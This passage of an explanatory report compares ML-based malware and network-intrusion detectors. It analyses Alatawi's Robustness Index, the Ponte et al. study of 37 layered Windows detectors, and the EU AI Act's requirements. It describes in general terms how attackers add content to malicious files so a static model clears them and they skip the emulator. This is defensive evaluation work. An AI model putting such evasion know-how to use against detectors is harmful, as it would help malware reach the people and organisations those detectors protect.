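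This usefully corrects alarming reports based on public malware collections, but 12 out of 405 is not an estimate of *q*. The sample includes malware that only imitates an AI brand, which has nothing to do with evading a detector. An attacker can also adapt malware by hand, without AI.

McBroom also writes that Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every sample on its way to a customer. Malware that the products failed to notice would not appear in their records, so this is weak evidence that nothing got through. The records also exclude computers protected by other companies or by nobody. Palo Alto Networks sells these products and benefits from the conclusion that existing protection is enough.

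Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* gives a similar count from a year of customer cases ending in June 2026. Of 86 cases that staff had tagged as AI activity, 34 were genuine, and investigators added four more. In 35 of these 38 cases, the attackers abused AI brands or products, usually by offering fake software. Only three involved attackers who used AI themselves, and one of those was the test laboratory. Another 25 of the 86 tagged cases were false alarms, in which harmless developer tools had set off behavioural detections.

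A proper estimate of *q* would need a random sample of attacks, including those that detectors missed, and a way to tell which ones had been altered to avoid detection. The PyPI releases that Montaruli and colleagues studied come closest to this, because the sample did not depend on one company's alarms. Most of the malicious releases contained none of the obfuscation tested.

The evidence suggests that *q* varies with the product. It is probably higher for a widely sold malware scanner, which criminals can buy and test, than for a network detector that one company built for itself. A buyer of the scanner therefore has good reason to prefer B, while the owner of the network detector might reasonably choose A, especially if other defences can catch attacks it misses.

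### Minimum requirements, weighted scores and the frontier

The simplest way to choose is to set minimum requirements and reject every detector that fails one. A buyer might demand a false-positive rate of at most 0.01%, a detection rate of at least 80% and a way to restore quarantined files. Under this method, a high detection rate can't make up for an unacceptable weakness, but the detectors that pass aren't ranked. It can also reject a very good detector for narrowly missing one requirement.

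A weighted score combines the properties into one number. If robust detection has weight *w* and ordinary detection has weight 1 − *w*, A scores 95(1 − *w*) + 38*w* and B scores 85(1 − *w*) + 76.5*w*. These are the break-even formulas with *w* in place of *q*, so giving the two rates equal weight amounts to assuming that half of all attackers adapt. A buyer who considers that too high should use a lower weight.

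Weights for transparency and controllability are harder to justify, because nobody knows how much extra detection an undo function is worth. A weighted score also lets strength in one area make up for failure in another, so a high enough detection rate could outweigh the lack of an off switch.

The Pareto frontier requires no weights for the criteria, but it often leaves several candidates and is sensitive to small differences. A detector can stay on the frontier because it scored 0.1 points higher in one test, even if the next test would reverse the order.

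The methods work better in sequence. The buyer can first set minimum requirements for false alarms, essential controls and auditor access, because failing on any of these can make a detector unusable. The frontier can then be used to remove clearly inferior candidates. To choose among the rest, the buyer can try several plausible values of *q*. If the same detector is best at all of them, an exact estimate of *q* is unnecessary.

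### The Robustness Index

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, proposes a single score for network detectors:

Robustness Index = (balanced accuracy + macro-F1 − attack success rate + 1) / 3.

The first two measures come from a test set that includes altered attacks, and the result lies between 0 and 1. Here the attack success rate is the share of all altered attacks that the detector labels normal, including those it would have missed without the alteration.

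Two very different detectors can have the same index. A detector with balanced accuracy and macro-F1 of 0.90 and an attack success rate of 0.40 scores 0.80, and so does one with balanced accuracy and macro-F1 of 0.75 and an attack success rate of 0.10. The first misses four in ten altered attacks. The second might catch 90% of attacks but flag 40% of benign traffic, which would make it useless on most networks.

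The index also shares balanced accuracy's weakness when attacks are rare. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.98 can still raise about 20,000 false alarms a day on the network with 1,000,000 events.

The three terms also overlap. In the tests of undefended models, each altered attack that goes undetected lowers balanced accuracy and macro-F1 and raises the attack success rate. The index therefore counts the same miss three times, although the formula appears to weight its terms equally.

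Alatawi used the index to compare fifteen models on network traffic under eight attacks. The attacks were designed on one neural network and then tried on the other models. The best defence combined many decision trees and trained them on altered attacks. It scored 0.98, while the undefended models averaged 0.68.

The paper gives the average attack success rate without a defence as 0.41 in the abstract and 0.56 in the main text. The main text is probably right, because only 0.56 produces an index of 0.68 when combined with the published averages for the other two measures, 0.79 and 0.80. The defence lowered the attack success rate to 0.03.

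That 0.03 is an average over eight attacks. Seven never succeeded against the defended model, and the eighth succeeded 27% of the time. An attacker who could choose would use the eighth. Replacing 0.03 with 0.27 lowers the index to 0.90, before allowing for the effect on the other two terms.

The comparison between defended and undefended models is also uneven. Undefended models sorted traffic into two classes, normal and attack, while defended models had a third class for altered attacks. If a defended model labels an altered attack as an ordinary attack, that counts as an error, even though it would still raise an alarm.

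The defended model had also trained on examples of all eight attacks. A separate classifier identified with 97% accuracy which attack had altered a flow, so the attack programs evidently left recognisable traces. The defence may have learned those traces, in which case a new attack program could be much more effective against it. The attacks also changed only feature values, not real traffic.

Alatawi recommends reporting the index alongside its components and does not offer it as proof of robustness. But a buyer who has the components has little need for the index. The false-positive rate and the detection rate under each attack would be more useful.

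### Thirty-seven layered malware detectors

Buyers usually choose a complete product rather than a single model. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built 37 versions of a Windows malware detector and compared their accuracy, robustness and use of computing resources. Each version has the usual three levels: signatures (with a list of known harmless files), a static model made of decision trees, and a dynamic model. The dynamic model is a neural network that examines a record of the file's behaviour in an emulator, a program that imitates a Windows computer.

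The third level is by far the slowest. Emulating one file takes about 8.1 seconds, while extracting the features for the static model takes about 0.26 seconds.

In the standard version, the static model can flag a file as malicious but cannot clear it as benign, so every unflagged file goes to the emulator. The other 36 versions save time by letting the static model clear files too. They classify a file as benign if the static model's probability of malware is at or below a small limit δ, and as malicious if it is at or above 1 − δ. Only files in between go to the emulator.

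Ponte and colleagues tried twelve values of δ, from 0.0001 to 0.037, in three designs. The first trains both models on all the data and filters files only when deployed. The second also excludes files the signature level has already identified from the static model's training data. The third trains the dynamic model only on files the static model was uncertain about. At the highest δ, that left 3,373 emulator reports for training instead of 67,611.

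#### Filtering saved time at little cost in ordinary detection

The standard version needed at least four seconds per file, about ten times as long as most of the others. Only about half the test files were benign, and almost every benign file goes through all three levels, so the average would approach 8.4 seconds where nearly all files are benign. At that rate, checking 1,000,000 new files a day would keep about 97 emulators running around the clock.

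The first two designs and the standard version also took at least 100 hours to train, mostly because of emulation. The third design trained fastest. At the highest δ, it still caught about 96% of unaltered malware, with a false-positive rate of about 1%.

Among the filtered versions, sending fewer files to the emulator raised the detection rate. The dynamic model was less accurate than the static one, so letting it decide on more files produced more mistakes. A buyer who considered only ordinary accuracy and speed would readily choose heavy filtering.

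#### Filtering also opened a shortcut

Ponte and colleagues then added content to 700 malicious files without changing their behaviour. They tested four levels of attacker knowledge: none, the signatures only, the static model only, or both. They counted an attack on a file as successful if any attack method available at that level made the file evade detection.

The standard version was the most robust at almost every level of knowledge, and the third design was the least robust. Two effects explain most of the difference.

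First, filtering lets an attacker avoid the emulator by fooling only the static model. Suppose the static model gives an altered file a malware probability of 0.03. The standard version sends the file to the emulator, and so does a filtered version with δ at 0.003. With δ at 0.037, the file passes as benign without further examination.

Second, a dynamic model trained on less data is a weaker backup. The one trained on 3,373 reports stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two levels.

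More filtering did not always reduce robustness. All three designs did best at intermediate values of δ. In the third design, the best version had a detection rate under attack that was on average less than 10% below that of the standard version.

The signature level stopped about 75% of the attacks on the standard version when attackers did not know the signatures, and about 25% when they did. Signatures correctly classified about 13% of all unaltered test files, which is at most about 28% of the malware, so much of the 75% probably came from signatures matching content that the attacks had added. An attacker who knew the signatures could choose other content.

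Attacks also slowed the systems. Added content makes files larger and slower to examine, and files that pass the first two levels without a verdict are run in an emulator. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could overload a detector this way. If they could, sending every uncertain file to the emulator would improve robustness but make the system easier to overload.

#### Four recommendations

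Ponte and colleagues recommend a different version for each of four situations.

| Situation | Recommended version | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No single constraint dominates | third design, δ = 0.003 | not the best on any measure |
| Computing power is scarce in training and in use | third design, δ = 0.037 | easy to evade through the static model |
| Training can be slow, but verdicts must be fast | first design, δ = 0.003 | at least 100 hours of training |
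| Detection and robustness matter most | standard version | at least four seconds per file |

No version is best in all four situations, and more computing power could change the choice. A company that can afford more emulators can have the standard version's robustness without the queues, though each file would still take seconds.

The robustness results are probably optimistic, and Ponte and colleagues describe them as an upper bound. They attacked the signatures and the static model, then tested the altered files on the full system. They did not try to evade the dynamic model or adapt an attack to the system's final verdict, because running the emulator at every step would have taken too long.

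Some details of the test may also inflate the results for ordinary detection. The malware dates from April 2022 but the signatures date from April 2025, so the people who wrote them had three years to learn about those files. The researchers also left out files that the emulator could not run. A product has to classify such files, which risks either false alarms or missed malware. These problems affect all 37 versions, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute figures.

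The study does not compare transparency or controllability, so a buyer would need to check, for instance, whether staff can see which level cleared a file and can manually send a doubtful one to the emulator. Sending files manually would partly reduce the risk that filtering lets a malicious file skip the emulator.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, addresses all four properties in its rules for *high-risk* systems, a legal category for AI that could seriously affect people's safety or rights.

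| Property | Article | What a high-risk system must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 15 | an appropriate level throughout the system's life, with the figures stated in its instructions |
| Robustness | 15 | resilience to errors and faults, and protection against evasion and poisoning |
| Transparency | 13 | enough information for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it properly |
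| Controllability | 14 | effective human oversight, including ways to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system |

The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than this discussion does. Article 15 places evasion and poisoning under "cybersecurity" and uses "robustness" mainly for errors, faults and harmful feedback loops in systems that keep learning. A supplier's statement about robustness under the Act may therefore not cover evasion.

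The Act works like a set of minimum requirements for the four properties and does not rank them, so high accuracy cannot make up for a missing stop function. But it sets no numerical limits, and terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently transparent" leave room for judgement based on a system's purpose. The articles also depend on one another, as Article 13 requires the instructions to state the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that users can expect, and to describe the oversight measures in Article 14.

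Article 13 covers transparency to the organisation that uses the system, not to the general public. A supplier can meet it without publishing the trained model, which is consistent with the argument for telling customers more than attackers.

Most intrusion detectors and malware scanners probably fall outside these rules. The Act treats safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, as high-risk, but recital 55, in the Act's explanatory introduction, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A recital guides how courts interpret a law but does not create a binding exemption by itself.

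Because of the word "solely", a system that detects intrusions and also controls a safety shutdown at a power station might not qualify. The recital also does not cover other routes into the high-risk category. For example, the Act lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, so a tool that scores employees as possible insider threats might be high-risk, depending on its intended use.

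The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including critical infrastructure and employment. The rules will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as machinery and medical devices.
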